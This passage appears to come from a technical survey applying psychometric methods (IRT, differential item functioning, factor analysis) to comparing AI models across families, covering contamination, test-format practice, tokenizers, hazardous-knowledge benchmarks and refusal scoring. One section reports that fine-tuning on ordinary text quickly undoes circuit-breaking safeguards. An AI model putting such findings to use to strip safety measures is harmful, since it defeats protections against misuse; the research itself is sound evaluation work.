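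$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \theta_m + \beta_i - \lVert z_m - w_i\rVert$$

Here θ_m is the overall performance of model m, β_i is the easiness of item i, and the last term is the distance between the model's position z_m and the item's position w_i. A model does better than its overall performance would suggest on nearby items and worse on distant ones. Without the distance term, this is the Rasch model, in which the same items are hardest for every AI model.

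OpenBuddy and Smaug, two models with 70 billion parameters each, score 64.97% and 64.85%, a difference of seven correct answers. OpenBuddy does better on questions about the order of adjectives, and Smaug does better on logical deduction with three objects. Both are fine-tunes of Llama 3, so this difference in strengths occurs within one family.

Two Mistral 7B models are even more alike, differing only in the method their developer used to tune them on preferences between answers. Of BBH's 250 questions about humorous edits to names, one model solves 109 and the other 113. But the first scores about 30 points higher than the second when the correct option is A, and about 35 points lower when it is C.

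Such patterns appear across much of the map. In several tasks, items with the answer "Yes" lie in one region and items with the answer "No" in another. On Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, one Gemma fine-tune answers all 122 "Yes" items correctly and none of the 128 "No" items, as it would if it always answered "Yes". Another Gemma fine-tune gets every "No" item right and every "Yes" item wrong. An analyst whose panel included the first fine-tune but not the second might report that "No" items are biased against Gemma.

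Luo and colleagues then give each model a separate effect for each correct answer, so they can calculate its score with and without these effects. A fine-tune of Phi-3-mini and a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solve nearly the same number of items (3,253 and 3,239), but removing the answer effects moves the Phi model from rank 396 to 814 and the Llama model from 344 to 97. These are extreme cases. Across all 1,348 models, the median move is 61 places, or 22 when the effects can also vary by task.

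The adjusted ranking is not necessarily the true one, because an answer effect can reflect real differences between the items that have those answers as well as a habit of choosing certain options. In a separate evaluation of 17 models on four benchmarks, Luo and colleagues compared scoring answers by the likelihood of an option's label with scoring them by the likelihood of its text. The correlation between the ranking from label scoring and the ranking from text scoring without labels was .98 before adjustment for label effects and .88 after.

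Answer effects also do not fully explain the differences. In a sample of 100 models, adding the map to a statistical model that already included effects for every combination of task and answer improved predictions of held-out responses in all ten tests.

### Order of difficulty and shared failures

A direct way to check invariance is to estimate item difficulties separately in two groups of models and correlate them. Paquin and Jain did this for early and recent models on MMLU and found a correlation of about 86% of the attainable maximum. If the difficulties are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.86 means that about one pair of items in six changes order between the two generations. The comparison is between generations rather than developers, and it can't separate changes in how the items behave from changes in which developers had released models.

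Two unreviewed final projects from a 2026 Stanford course on AI measurement address model families more directly, but neither adds much evidence. In *Benchmark Items as Measurement Instruments*, Liu selected BBH items by their DIF. According to Zheng and Yang, this changed the gap between held-out Llama and Qwen models. Liu did not compare the selected items with matched random subsets, however, so some of the change may come from using a different or shorter test. Xu's *Benchmark Drift* examines how stable item parameters are across generations and architecture families on the Open LLM Leaderboard. According to Zheng and Yang's comparison of related work, it only partly covers family DIF and does not validate its results on held-out models.

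Shared failures may look like evidence against large shifts, since items that models from different developers all fail would seem to be hard for everyone. The Phi and DeepSeek models in Luo and colleagues' study both fail on 1,436 BBH items, compared with about 1,098 expected if their failures were unrelated. The DeepSeek model fails on 57% of the items that the Phi model fails on, but on only 33% of those that the Phi model solves. Luo and colleagues chose this pair to illustrate a contrast, so typical pairs may well share more failures.

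But shared failures are a poor test of invariance. Suppose a model from family A has an 80% chance of success on half of the tasks and a 20% chance on the other half. If the tasks are invariant, an equally able model from family B has the same chances, and we would expect both models to fail on the same 34% of tasks. Now suppose every task has DIF of one logit, favouring family B on half of the easy tasks and half of the hard ones, and family A on the rest. The expected share of joint failures falls only to 33%. Most of the overlap comes from the difference between easy and hard tasks, so even large shifts in individual tasks can barely change it.

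### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

When too few models are available to estimate task difficulties, an assessor may instead use human experts' ratings or the time people take to solve the tasks. This assumes that tasks have about the same order of difficulty for people as for models. *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, provides evidence against this assumption.

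Zeinfeld and colleagues compared students with six chatbots, an older and a newer version from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newer ones were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each chatbot took two tests 20 times. One was a 22-question chemistry test that 931 high-school students had taken, and the other was the 40-question quantitative section of a university entrance exam that over 4,800 people had taken. The researchers used logistic regression with a minimum effect size, and flagged ten questions on each test for differential item functioning.

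Students and chatbots had similar average scores in chemistry (71% and 76%), but they had trouble with different questions. The table shows four of the flagged questions.

| Chemistry question | Students correct | Chatbots correct |
|---|---|---|
| 6: reading a diagram of particles in solution | 92% | 48% |
| 15: inferring a gas law from the wording | 78% | 37% |
| 17: conservation of mass in a whole system | 48% | 98% |
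| 19: assigning oxidation states | 37% | 80% |

Across all 22 questions, the published human and model success rates have a rank correlation of only about 0.05. With so few questions, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly −0.4 to 0.5, but even a correlation of 0.5 would be low for using human difficulty in place of model difficulty.

Two subject experts reviewed the flagged chemistry questions. They concluded that the chatbots did well where they could apply formal rules, including on questions with wrong options designed to attract students with common misconceptions. The chatbots did worse on questions that involved diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations. The experts did not review unflagged questions, so it is unclear how distinctive these features are of the flagged ones.

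The number of flagged questions is less reliable than the raw success rates. The 120 chatbot responses come from only six models, so the significance tests flag questions too easily. As a check, Zeinfeld and colleagues replaced the chatbots with random samples of students. Logistic regression then produced almost no false positives, except on three chemistry questions that discriminated poorly between strong and weak students. But each response in those samples came from a different student, so the check could not detect errors caused by running the same model repeatedly. The study also used the Mantel–Haenszel test, but for every question that both methods flagged, the published direction of the difference is the opposite of the one from logistic regression. The raw chemistry scores agree with logistic regression, so the two columns of the Mantel–Haenszel table may have been swapped.

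How much an inaccurate human rating matters depends on how the assessor uses it. If both developers' models attempt the same tasks, the assessor can compare their scores without human ratings, and a wrong rating mainly affects claims such as "this model can do what takes a professional four hours". If each developer's models attempt only that developer's tasks, human ratings may be the only link between the two sets, and errors in the ratings cause errors in the linking constant. In the chemistry data, question 6 was 2.5 logits harder for chatbots than for students, while question 19 was 1.9 logits easier. A link based on student success rates would therefore be wrong by 4.4 logits if one set contained only tasks like question 6 and the other only tasks like question 19. Real task sets would be more mixed, but a smaller error could still arise if one developer's tasks relied on screenshots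 and the other's were pure text.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used IRT to rank the examples in six datasets by difficulty from the outputs of thousands of language models, without using human ratings. This avoids the problem that people and models find different items hard, but difficulty can still differ between model families. If most models in the sample are Llama fine-tunes, the ratings will mostly reflect what is hard for Llama.

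### Which comparisons the shifts disturb

In Zheng and Yang's data, the effect of item selection persists when two models' scores are close but fades as the gap grows. In the four benchmarks where low-DIF items reversed more cross-family pairs than random items did, they reversed 7% to 24% of pairs within five points of each other, compared with 2% to 6% for random items. These percentages include near ties, so the rate for pairs four or five points apart is lower. Frontier models are often within five points of each other, and Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Lost in Benchmarks?* that benchmarks separate the top models poorly.

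Hazard assessments use far fewer items, so shifts in difficulty cancel out less fully. Suppose a model from family A has a 50% chance of success on every task, and the tasks' difficulties for family B differ by random amounts that average zero, with a standard deviation of one logit. The resulting gap in expected scores between two equally able models has a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points on 40 tasks and 0.7 points on 1,000 tasks. With one run per task, random variation in the models' success would add a larger error on the 40 tasks, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. Ten runs per task would reduce that error to about 3.4 points but would not reduce the gap caused by DIF.

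This calculation assumes the shifts are independent, which is probably too optimistic. On MMLU's 14,042 items, independent shifts of this size would create a gap of only about 0.2 points, which seems too small to explain why 41% of near ties reverse. Zheng and Yang's topic results suggest related items tend to shift in the same direction. A cyber set in which half the tasks involve web servers could therefore favour one family by much more than 3.3 points.

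If shifts in item difficulty are the only concern, an assessor can reasonably conclude that a model solving 60% of a large, varied task set is ahead of one solving 40%. A lead of 60% to 59% between models from different families is weak evidence of which is more capable, and a difference on a single task is even weaker evidence.

The stable overall rankings do not rule out a shift that affects every item equally, because such a shift would change a family's scores on both the low-DIF items and the discarded ones.

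## Is the item biased, or does it measure a second capability?

A stable difference in an item's difficulty between model families may come from a second ability rather than a fault in the item. Most realistic tasks draw on more than one ability. If two families differ in an ability that the analyst has left out of the statistical model, an item that requires it can look biased even though AI models that are equal in every relevant ability are equally likely to solve it.

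### How a second ability produces apparent DIF

Consider a cyber task in which a model has to recognise a known type of flaw in a web server, then issue two hundred commands to turn it into a working exploit. Success depends on vulnerability knowledge, θ₁, and on long-run tool use, θ₂, which is the ability to keep such a sequence of commands on course. In the usual form of multidimensional IRT, the log-odds of success are

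$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d$$

where a₁ and a₂ are the task's discriminations on the two abilities and d sets its difficulty. Suppose the analyst matches models on θ₁ alone, using short questions about vulnerabilities, and family B's models are ahead by δ on θ₂ at every level of θ₁. The log-odds of matched models then differ by

$$[a_1\theta_1 + a_2(\theta_2+\delta) - d] - [a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 - d] = a_2\delta$$

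With a₂ = 0.8 and δ = 1.5, the task appears 1.2 logits easier for family B in a one-dimensional analysis. At the ability level where family A's models succeed 50% of the time, family B's succeed 77% of the time. On the ETS scale the shift is 2.8, nearly twice the cut-off for large DIF. But a₁, a₂ and d are the same for both families, so the task meets Meredith's condition when θ includes both abilities.

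This calculation uses the same tool-use ability for all models in a family that have the same level of knowledge. If tool-use ability instead varies around the family's average with a standard deviation of 1, the averaged success curves are flatter and the reported shift falls to about 1.1 logits.

The formula also lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other, which may not hold for real exploits. A model that can't recognise the flaw can't exploit it, however well it uses tools. Suppose instead that success requires two separate steps, recognising the flaw and using the tools, and that the chance of completing the tool-use step is 50% in family A and 82% in family B. Among models with a 95% chance of recognising the flaw, the success rates are 48% and 78%, a shift of about 1.3 logits. Among models with a 10% chance, they are 5% and 8%, a shift of 0.5 logits. The apparent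 DIF is now non-uniform and is largest among the most knowledgeable models.

Which items look biased also depends on the rest of the test. If the tasks have an average discrimination of 1 on knowledge and c on tool use, matching on the total score holds roughly θ₁ + cθ₂ constant. A model from family B that is δ ahead in tool use is then cδ behind in knowledge, and the reported shift on a task becomes

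$$(a_2 - a_1c)\,\delta$$

If fifteen of twenty tasks with a₁ = 1 have a₂ = 0.8 and the other five need no tool use (a₂ = 0), then c is 0.6. With δ = 1.5, the fifteen tasks appear 0.3 logits easier for family B, which ETS would class as negligible, and the other five appear 0.9 logits harder, which is large. The analyst would therefore flag only the five tasks that measure knowledge alone. If all twenty tasks needed tool use to the same degree, no task would show DIF, and the analyst would count family B's lead in tool use as cyber ability.

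### Does the second ability belong to the hazard?

Psychometricians call a second dimension auxiliary if the test is meant to cover it, and a nuisance if it is not. Whether long-run tool use is auxiliary or a nuisance in the exploit task depends on the threat being assessed. If the concern is an AI system attacking on its own, long-run tool use is part of the hazard, and dropping the task because of its DIF would discard evidence that family B is more dangerous. If the concern is a model advising a human attacker who types the commands, the human supplies the tool use and the task overstates family B's advantage. If θ₂ were instead the ability to submit an answer in the format the scoring script expects, it would be irrelevant to both threats and therefore a nuisance.

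All of these cases have the same equation and could have the same numbers, so the responses cannot distinguish between them. The data do not even determine which two abilities are in the model, because

$$a_1\theta_1 + a_2\theta_2 = \frac{a_1+a_2}{2}(\theta_1+\theta_2) + \frac{a_1-a_2}{2}(\theta_1-\theta_2)$$

An analyst can therefore replace knowledge and tool use with their sum and their difference without changing any prediction. The families are equal in knowledge and differ in tool use under the original description, but under the new one family B has more overall skill and leans towards tool use. Analysts can settle on one description by requiring certain items to depend on only one ability, but they must judge the items' content to choose them.

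Statistics can suggest whether a shift is peculiar to one item. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Cartography* that if an analyst omits a trait with variance σ² that affects two items with strengths b₁ and b₂, the items keep a covariance of b₁b₂σ² after adjustment for the abilities in the model. A flaw peculiar to one item would leave no such covariance. If two exploit tasks each have a discrimination of 0.8 on tool use, and tool use has a standard deviation of 1 across models, omitting it leaves a correlation of about 0.16 between the continuous responses that underlie pass and fail.

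The correlation shows that the two tasks share something besides knowledge, but not what it is. Hardy and colleagues' examples of omitted traits are a tendency to follow format instructions, prompting style and artefacts of a particular evaluator. Leaked solutions to a block of tasks would produce the same correlation, since models trained on them would do better on the whole block.

The assessor would learn more by changing the task than by further analyzing the same responses. They could divide the exploit into short stages and start each one from a correct intermediate state. If the gap between matched models closes, long-run tool use is the likely cause. If the gap remains, the cause is probably something else, such as knowledge of this server that the matching questions did not cover. The assessor would still have to decide whether the threat includes the ability that caused the gap.

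### How many abilities do benchmarks measure?

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) criticises the way researchers often report benchmark results as if they were general capabilities. Hardy and colleagues tested several accounts of what the results measure, using over 4,200 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They repeatedly drew a small random set of items from each of six benchmarks and fitted six structures to the responses. The benchmarks were MMLU-Pro, BBH, GPQA (graduate-level science questions), IFEval (following explicit instructions), MuSR (reasoning over several pieces of information) and the hardest level of MATH (mathematics problems).

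| Structure | RMSEA | CFI | SRMR | Held-out AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unrelated ability per benchmark | 0.090 | 0.344 | 0.215 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.059 | 0.760 | 0.131 | 0.90 |
| Benchmark abilities that depend on a general one | 0.054 | 0.803 | 0.123 | 0.94 |
| Correlated benchmark abilities | 0.054 | 0.804 | 0.123 | 0.73 |
| General ability plus unrelated specific ones | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.113 | 0.95 |
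| General ability plus correlated specific ones | 0.043 | 0.886 | 0.096 | 0.77 |

RMSEA, CFI and SRMR describe how closely a structure reproduces the correlations between items. By the usual standards, RMSEA should be at most 0.06, CFI at least 0.95 and SRMR at most 0.08. AUC measures how well a structure predicts responses left out of the fitting. It is the chance that the structure gives a randomly chosen success a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure.

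Hardy and colleagues prefer the fifth structure, a bifactor model, in which each item depends on a general ability and on an ability specific to its benchmark. The sixth reproduces the correlations better but predicts new responses much worse, a sign of overfitting. The bifactor model meets the cut-off for RMSEA but not for the other two measures. These cut-offs come from studies with a few hundred test-takers and fewer than 30 items, so missing them is not decisive. More seriously, all six structures left pairs of items correlated and, on the whole, underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks are related.

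The benchmark labels also explain less than the table suggests. When Hardy and colleagues shuffled the items among the benchmarks at random, the bifactor model's CFI fell from 0.843 to 0.797, still above the 0.760 for a model with a single general ability. Nearly half of its advantage over the simpler model therefore came from flexibility rather than benchmark-specific skills. An analyst who adds one ability per benchmark and then attributes the remaining family differences to biased items will probably misclassify some of them.

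Differences as large as the one assumed for the exploit task do occur on these specific abilities. After adjustment for model size and other types of tuning, models that their uploaders listed as using a chat template scored 1.82 units higher than other models on the ability specific to IFEval and 1.03 units lower on the one specific to MuSR. These are observational associations in data of uneven quality. But if one family consisted mostly of such models and another did not, IFEval items would look easier and MuSR items harder for the first family after matching on general ability.

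Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compare benchmarks in pairs in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and kept 48 benchmarks after removing those whose scores varied too little between models or that had formatting problems. For each suitable pair, they pooled the pass-or-fail responses, hid 20% of them and fitted the Rasch model twice, first with one ability for both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each. The gain in AUC on the hidden responses from adding the second ability shows how far the two benchmarks measure different things.

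| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from a second ability |
|---|---|
| Both on knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both on reasoning | 0.016 |
| One on knowledge, one on reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both on refusal of harmful requests | 0.021 |
| Both on over-refusal (refusing harmless requests) | 0.010 |
| One on refusal, one on over-refusal | 0.062 |

Reasoning benchmarks differ from knowledge benchmarks no more than they differ from each other, so these data don't support treating reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Refusal and over-refusal look clearly distinct. However, AI models that score well on one tend to score badly on the other, and a statistical model with one shared ability cannot represent an inverse relationship. Some of the 0.062 gain may therefore reflect a single tendency to refuse, which the two kinds of benchmark score in opposite directions.

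In a joint analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, Desai and colleagues found that a shared score format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). The effect of the shared concept disappeared when they only distinguished scoring by a language model from all other formats. Responsiveness to a particular kind of scoring is a plausible nuisance dimension for cyber tasks too. If one developer scores tasks by checking for a secret string and another has a language model grade a report, a family whose models write persuasive reports could score higher on the second set without being better at hacking.

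### What a hazardous-knowledge score reflects

A second ability can account for most of a test's score. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) applies multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six on general reasoning and ten from a safety suite. Without using the benchmarks' labels, the method recovered two main dimensions, which Ai2 identifies as safety and general reasoning. Ai2 found the same two when it repeated the analysis from scratch.

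One of the safety benchmarks, WMDP, tests dangerous knowledge in areas such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its scores correlate at −0.89 with general reasoning and at only 0.21 with safety, and the correlation with safety is not statistically significant. The first correlation is negative because models score higher in the suite if they lack the knowledge. If the score counted correct answers instead, the correlation would be 0.89, higher than those for GPQA (0.81) and MATH (0.70), which researchers use to measure reasoning.

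General reasoning thus accounts for about 79% of the variation in WMDP scores among these models. The correlation is probably slightly inflated, since WMDP's own questions helped to define the reasoning dimension. Among models with the same estimated reasoning ability, WMDP scores would still have a standard deviation 46% as large as that of all 100 models. Part of this remaining variation is noise, and part may be the hazardous knowledge that an assessor wants to isolate. Only the latter part helps show which of two models with equal reasoning ability knows more about pathogens.

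Whether reasoning is a nuisance in WMDP depends on the threat, as it did for tool use in the exploit task. Someone who wants a model to troubleshoot a dangerous procedure needs it to reason as well as recall facts, so an assessor of overall hazard may want the score to reflect both. An assessor checking whether a developer has removed dangerous knowledge needs to separate the two, because otherwise a weak model that never learned much would look well protected.

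BBQ, a test of reliance on social stereotypes, shows the same pattern more clearly. Ai2 finds that BBQ scores have a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and −0.06 with safety. Desai and colleagues independently find that model rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to rankings on other bias benchmarks. A typical question mentions two people who go to the gym and asks which is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may miss it because of prejudice or poor reading. A less capable family may therefore do worse on BBQ without its models being more prejudiced.

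The number and meaning of the dimensions depend on which benchmarks and models are analyzed. Only one of the 16 benchmarks in *BenchMIRT* tests hazardous knowledge, so a separate dimension for it might have been too small to stand out. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, by contrast, find three factors in safety benchmarks alone. The models in *BenchMIRT* all date from March 2025 or earlier, and a panel of 100 is small for estimating item parameters on two dimensions, given what Jiang and colleagues found for simpler statistical models.

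### Rating the demands of each item

Factor analysis and IRT infer abilities from the responses, so the results change with the models and benchmarks in the sample. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) instead introduces 18 rubrics for rating items from their text. Each rubric rates how much an item demands of one dimension, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven of the dimensions are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality (how unusual the item is) and volume (how much work it contains).

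A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks, producing 289,944 ratings, and the researchers checked its ratings against human ones. They ran 15 language models on the items and estimated each model's ability on each dimension from how its success declines as the demand on that dimension rises. In a simplified example with four dimensions, a system with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) should fail an item with demands (0, 4, 1, 0), because its second ability is lower than the item demands. Greater ability on the other dimensions does not compensate, as in the two-hurdle version of the exploit task.

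Such ratings could help distinguish bias from a second ability, since an analyst can use them to predict which items the second ability should affect. Suppose the analyst matches two families on general ability and finds that the gap between them widens by 0.3 logits with each level of demand for quantitative reasoning. That would suggest a real difference in quantitative skill. If an item's gap is 2 logits larger than its ratings predict, bias is a more plausible explanation. An analyst could estimate the trend from far fewer models than a test of a single item requires, because the estimate uses hundreds of items at once.

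Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that families could differ in this way. Ability on the knowledge dimensions depended mostly on model size, whereas models that reason at length before answering gained on quantitative and logical reasoning and on modelling other minds. Two models with equal knowledge can therefore differ substantially in reasoning. The ratings also predicted success on individual items better than methods based on text embeddings or fine-tuning did, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. Other researchers have reused the scales in *Scales++* (2025), which selects small subsets of items for cheaper evaluation and uses GPT-4o to rate items on 16 of the dimensions.

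However, an item gets one rating on each dimension, whichever model attempts it. The method therefore assumes that the item's demands are the same for every family, which is what a test for DIF should check. A rater can judge from the text that a task is commonplace and that many models may have seen something like it, but not that one developer trained on the published solution and another did not. As Zhou and colleagues emphasise, the demand levels don't depend on the population of models, but that alone doesn't make them equally accurate for every model.

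The choice of dimensions also depends on what the assessor thinks the test is for. Ten simple additions in one question are harder than one, but Zhou and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to volume and class it as extraneous, because the reasoning is no harder. By that logic, the two hundred commands in the exploit task would add mainly volume. But for an assessor worried about autonomous attacks, a model's ability to get through all two hundred without losing track may be the most important part of the hazard. Zhou and colleagues allow for additional scales, so an assessor could write one for long-run tool use.

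### Why a strong general factor is not enough

This effort might seem unnecessary if one general ability explains nearly everything, and there is substantial evidence for such an ability. In Hardy and colleagues' data, a single factor predicts held-out responses with an AUC of 0.90, and adding six specific factors raises this only to 0.95. The general factor also rises steeply with model size, and the estimated slope is very stable across samples of items. Ai2's reasoning dimension correlates at 0.94 or more with two different benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and BBH. An assessor with only a dozen models could hardly estimate more than one ability anyway. A one-dimensional score is a sensible choice for ranking models that range from very weak to very strong.

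The size of the general factor is less certain than its existence. In human data, bifactor models tend to exaggerate its size because the general factor absorbs correlations that have other causes. Hardy and colleagues note that nobody has studied whether this also happens with language models. Desai and colleagues did not separate the general dimension from the narrower concepts in their comparisons.

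Its strength also depends on the range of models in the sample. Suppose scores on two benchmarks correlate at 0.9 because both reflect general ability, along with separate, unrelated influences. Among frontier models whose general ability has only a third of the standard deviation, the correlation would fall to 0.5. Hardy and colleagues' rankings also agree less at the top. Leaderboard rank and estimated general ability have a rank correlation of 0.86, but only one model in the leaderboard's top 1% was also in the top 1% for general ability.

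Comparisons between developers depend on the variation that differs between families. Hardy and colleagues divided the variation in leaderboard scores among its sources. The interaction between a model's base architecture and the benchmark accounts for only 3% of the total, but its standard deviation is 3.2 score points, compared with 3.8 for the overall differences between architectures. An architecture's lead or deficit therefore varies across benchmarks almost as much as architectures differ overall. The data are too sparse for these figures to be precise, and they do not show how much of the interaction comes from real second abilities and how much from biased items.

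High correlations between benchmarks also fail to establish invariance for the simpler reason that they can persist when a benchmark favors one family. Suppose general ability has a standard deviation of 2 logits in both families, which have the same average and each supply half of the models. Benchmark X measures ability perfectly, and so does benchmark Y, except that every item on Y is one logit easier for family B. The two benchmarks would still correlate at 0.97. If every item on both were one logit easier for family B, they would correlate perfectly even though both overstated that family's ability. Scalar invariance requires the same score to mean the same ability in each family, but correlations only show whether models keep their relative positions from one benchmark to the next.

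A direct test would fit the same structure to each family separately and compare the loadings and intercepts. Hardy and colleagues, Ai2, and Desai and colleagues instead estimate one structure from all developers' models together. Desai and colleagues' data average fewer than two models per family, which is too few for separate estimates. The leaderboard has enough models for this in its largest open families, but many are fine-tunes of the same few base models.

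## How do training data, tokenizers and post-training change what an item measures?

Zheng and Yang found no feature of a question's text that explained which model family it favoured. The causes may therefore lie in how developers train, tune and run their models. An assessor who knows why a task's difficulty has shifted can decide whether to replace the task, rescore it or keep it as evidence of a real difference in capability.

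### Test items in the training data

A model can solve a task by recalling a published solution. Suppose one family's models do this with probability m, and otherwise succeed with the probability P that their ability gives them. Their overall chance is then

$$P' = m + (1-m)P$$

With m = 0.3, a weak model's chance of success rises from 20% to 44%, while a strong model's rises from 90% to 93%. These are shifts of 1.15 and 0.39 logits, so exposure helps weak models most and produces non-uniform DIF. If strong models memorise more than weak ones, the pattern will be less clear.

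Developers can search their training data for copies of test items, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) notes in a review of how benchmarks leak that a search for matching strings misses paraphrases. Test material can also enter through datasets derived from a benchmark. Even if no test material enters the training data, a developer who repeatedly checks candidate models against the same test will tend to pick those that happen to do well on it.

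*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compares 1,535 training tasks for AI agents with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks. It checks for exact matches, near-duplicates and similarity in meaning. However, it compares only the task descriptions, not the reference answers, so it could miss a training task that teaches the same solution as a benchmark item but describes the task differently.

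To measure how much exposure changes an item's difficulty, an assessor needs two models that are identical except that only one has trained on the item. Assessors usually can't train such a pair, but they can write new tasks that require the same abilities as the published ones. If one model family leads on the published tasks but not on the new ones, exposure is the likely reason. Rewording the published tasks is a weaker test, because the developer may have trained on paraphrases too.

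### Practice on the test's format

Developers can also prepare models for a kind of test without using any of its items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, regard this as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Their examples include mixing question-and-answer data into the initial training and choosing training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

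One study compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023. For the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The study then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. This reduced the newer models' lead to half a point on each test. Models trained with more computation still scored higher, so the fine-tuning had not just brought every model to the same maximum score.

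To check the explanation, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues reproduced the gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice data. The copies then scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice reduced the lead to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Another experiment changed the question format instead of the models. It used ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag. When each model's answer was taken to be the option whose text it rated most likely, newer models had no significant lead over older ones. When the prompt listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the newer models were far ahead. Memorising the questions would probably have helped in both formats, so practice with multiple-choice prompts explains the difference better than exposure to the test items does.

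Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report that some families looked markedly better than others before the adjustment but not after it. This is direct evidence that practice can distort comparisons between families, though it concerns total scores of models from 2024 or earlier. If practice makes every multiple-choice item easier by the same amount, the gain will look like higher ability in a DIF test on a purely multiple-choice exam. It can appear as DIF only if the exam mixes formats, such as multiple-choice questions and hands-on cyber tasks.

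*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked individual facts through training. Models became competent at completing a sentence with a fact after 70,000 training steps, at picking the fact from a list after 99,000, and at picking out the wrong statement from a list after 868,000. Once a model had shown that it knew a fact in another format, it also showed this in multiple choice by the expected step in 72% of cases, but in sentence completion in only 32%. An item therefore measures both whether a model has learned a fact and whether it can produce that fact in a particular format.

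### Removing hazardous text before training

Some developers filter dangerous material out of the training data. The effect is easiest to see in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The models had the same architecture and saw the same amount of text, but the researchers removed documents related to biological threats from the training data for some of them. Their strong filter dropped any document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed about 8% of the initial training documents.

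The filtered models performed about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests. They did no better than chance on a version of WMDP's biology questions that scores each answer separately instead of listing the options. An analyst who matched these models on general ability would find large DIF on the biology items. The items would be working properly, because the filtered models know less about the subject.

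The multiple-choice version is harder to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, while their unfiltered model scored about 50%. They therefore also used a subset without the questions that three other language models could answer from the options alone. On the full set, a model family that picks answers using cues such as length could appear to have knowledge that its developer had removed.

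They also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Both methods lowered scores on ordinary tests of the subject. They then wrote 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when they had the abstract, but circuit-broken models often failed even with it. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores.

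Suppose developer A filters its training data, developer B uses circuit breaking, and their models get the same low score. The score means different things for the two models, because A's becomes more useful to someone who can supply documents and B's to someone who can fine-tune it. An assessor can distinguish these cases by asking each model the same questions with and without documents, and again after harmless fine-tuning if its weights are open.

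### Where the tokenizer cuts the text

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary and passes them to the model only as numbers, so the model has to learn from its training data which characters each piece contains. This matters most for tasks that depend on individual characters and their positions.

Some tokenizers give every digit its own token, while others group up to three digits, starting from the left. Grouping from the left splits 1234 into 123 and 4 but keeps 567 whole, so to add the two numbers, a model has to match the 4 with the 7 in 567. Grouping from the right would split 1234 into 1 and 234, and the model could add 234 and 567 as units.

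Spelling, ciphers, chemical notation and DNA cause similar trouble. A model has to know how every token is spelled to replace each letter with the one three places later in the alphabet, and the encoded text contains few of the common words that get their own tokens. In SMILES, a text notation for molecules, chloromethane is CCl, where C is carbon and Cl is chlorine. A tokenizer that treats CC as a common pair may cut this into CC and l, splitting the symbol for chlorine. Cells read protein-coding DNA in groups of three letters, but a tokenizer may cut ATGGCC into pieces of two or four. Inserting one letter can also change how the tokenizer cuts the letters after it.

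Two families with different tokenizers could therefore score differently on a chemistry question even if their models have learned the same chemistry. The gap should be largest on items with long numbers, formulas, ciphers or sequences, and should shrink when the same question is written in words. It may disappear if the models can run code, since a program can add numbers or shift letters.

The best way to test whether tokenization affects an item's difficulty is to change the token boundaries while keeping the model fixed. Most vocabularies allow the same text to be split in several ways, so an analyst with an open model can feed it a string one character at a time. With a closed model, the analyst can insert separators, for example by writing 1,234 for 1234. Separators change the prompt as well as the tokens, so the analyst should also try them in unhelpful places, such as 12,34. A drop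 in performance is hard to interpret, because the model may rarely have seen the new splits in training. If performance improves only with the helpful splits, the usual tokenization was probably making the item harder.

The idea that tokenizers cause DIF between model families remains a conjecture, and the existing data on families do little to test it. In each of Paquin and Jain's three comparisons with Llama models on MMLU, the share of items with moderate or large DIF was about 7 percentage points higher in science and mathematics subjects than in the rest. Those subjects contain more numbers and formulas, but they also differ in many other ways, and Zheng and Yang's high-DIF items did not reliably involve more quantitative reasoning.

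### Refusals scored as failures

Post-training teaches a model, among other things, when to decline a request. If the scoring script records a refusal as a failure, a model that refuses a share r of the tasks has a success rate of

$$P' = (1-r)P$$

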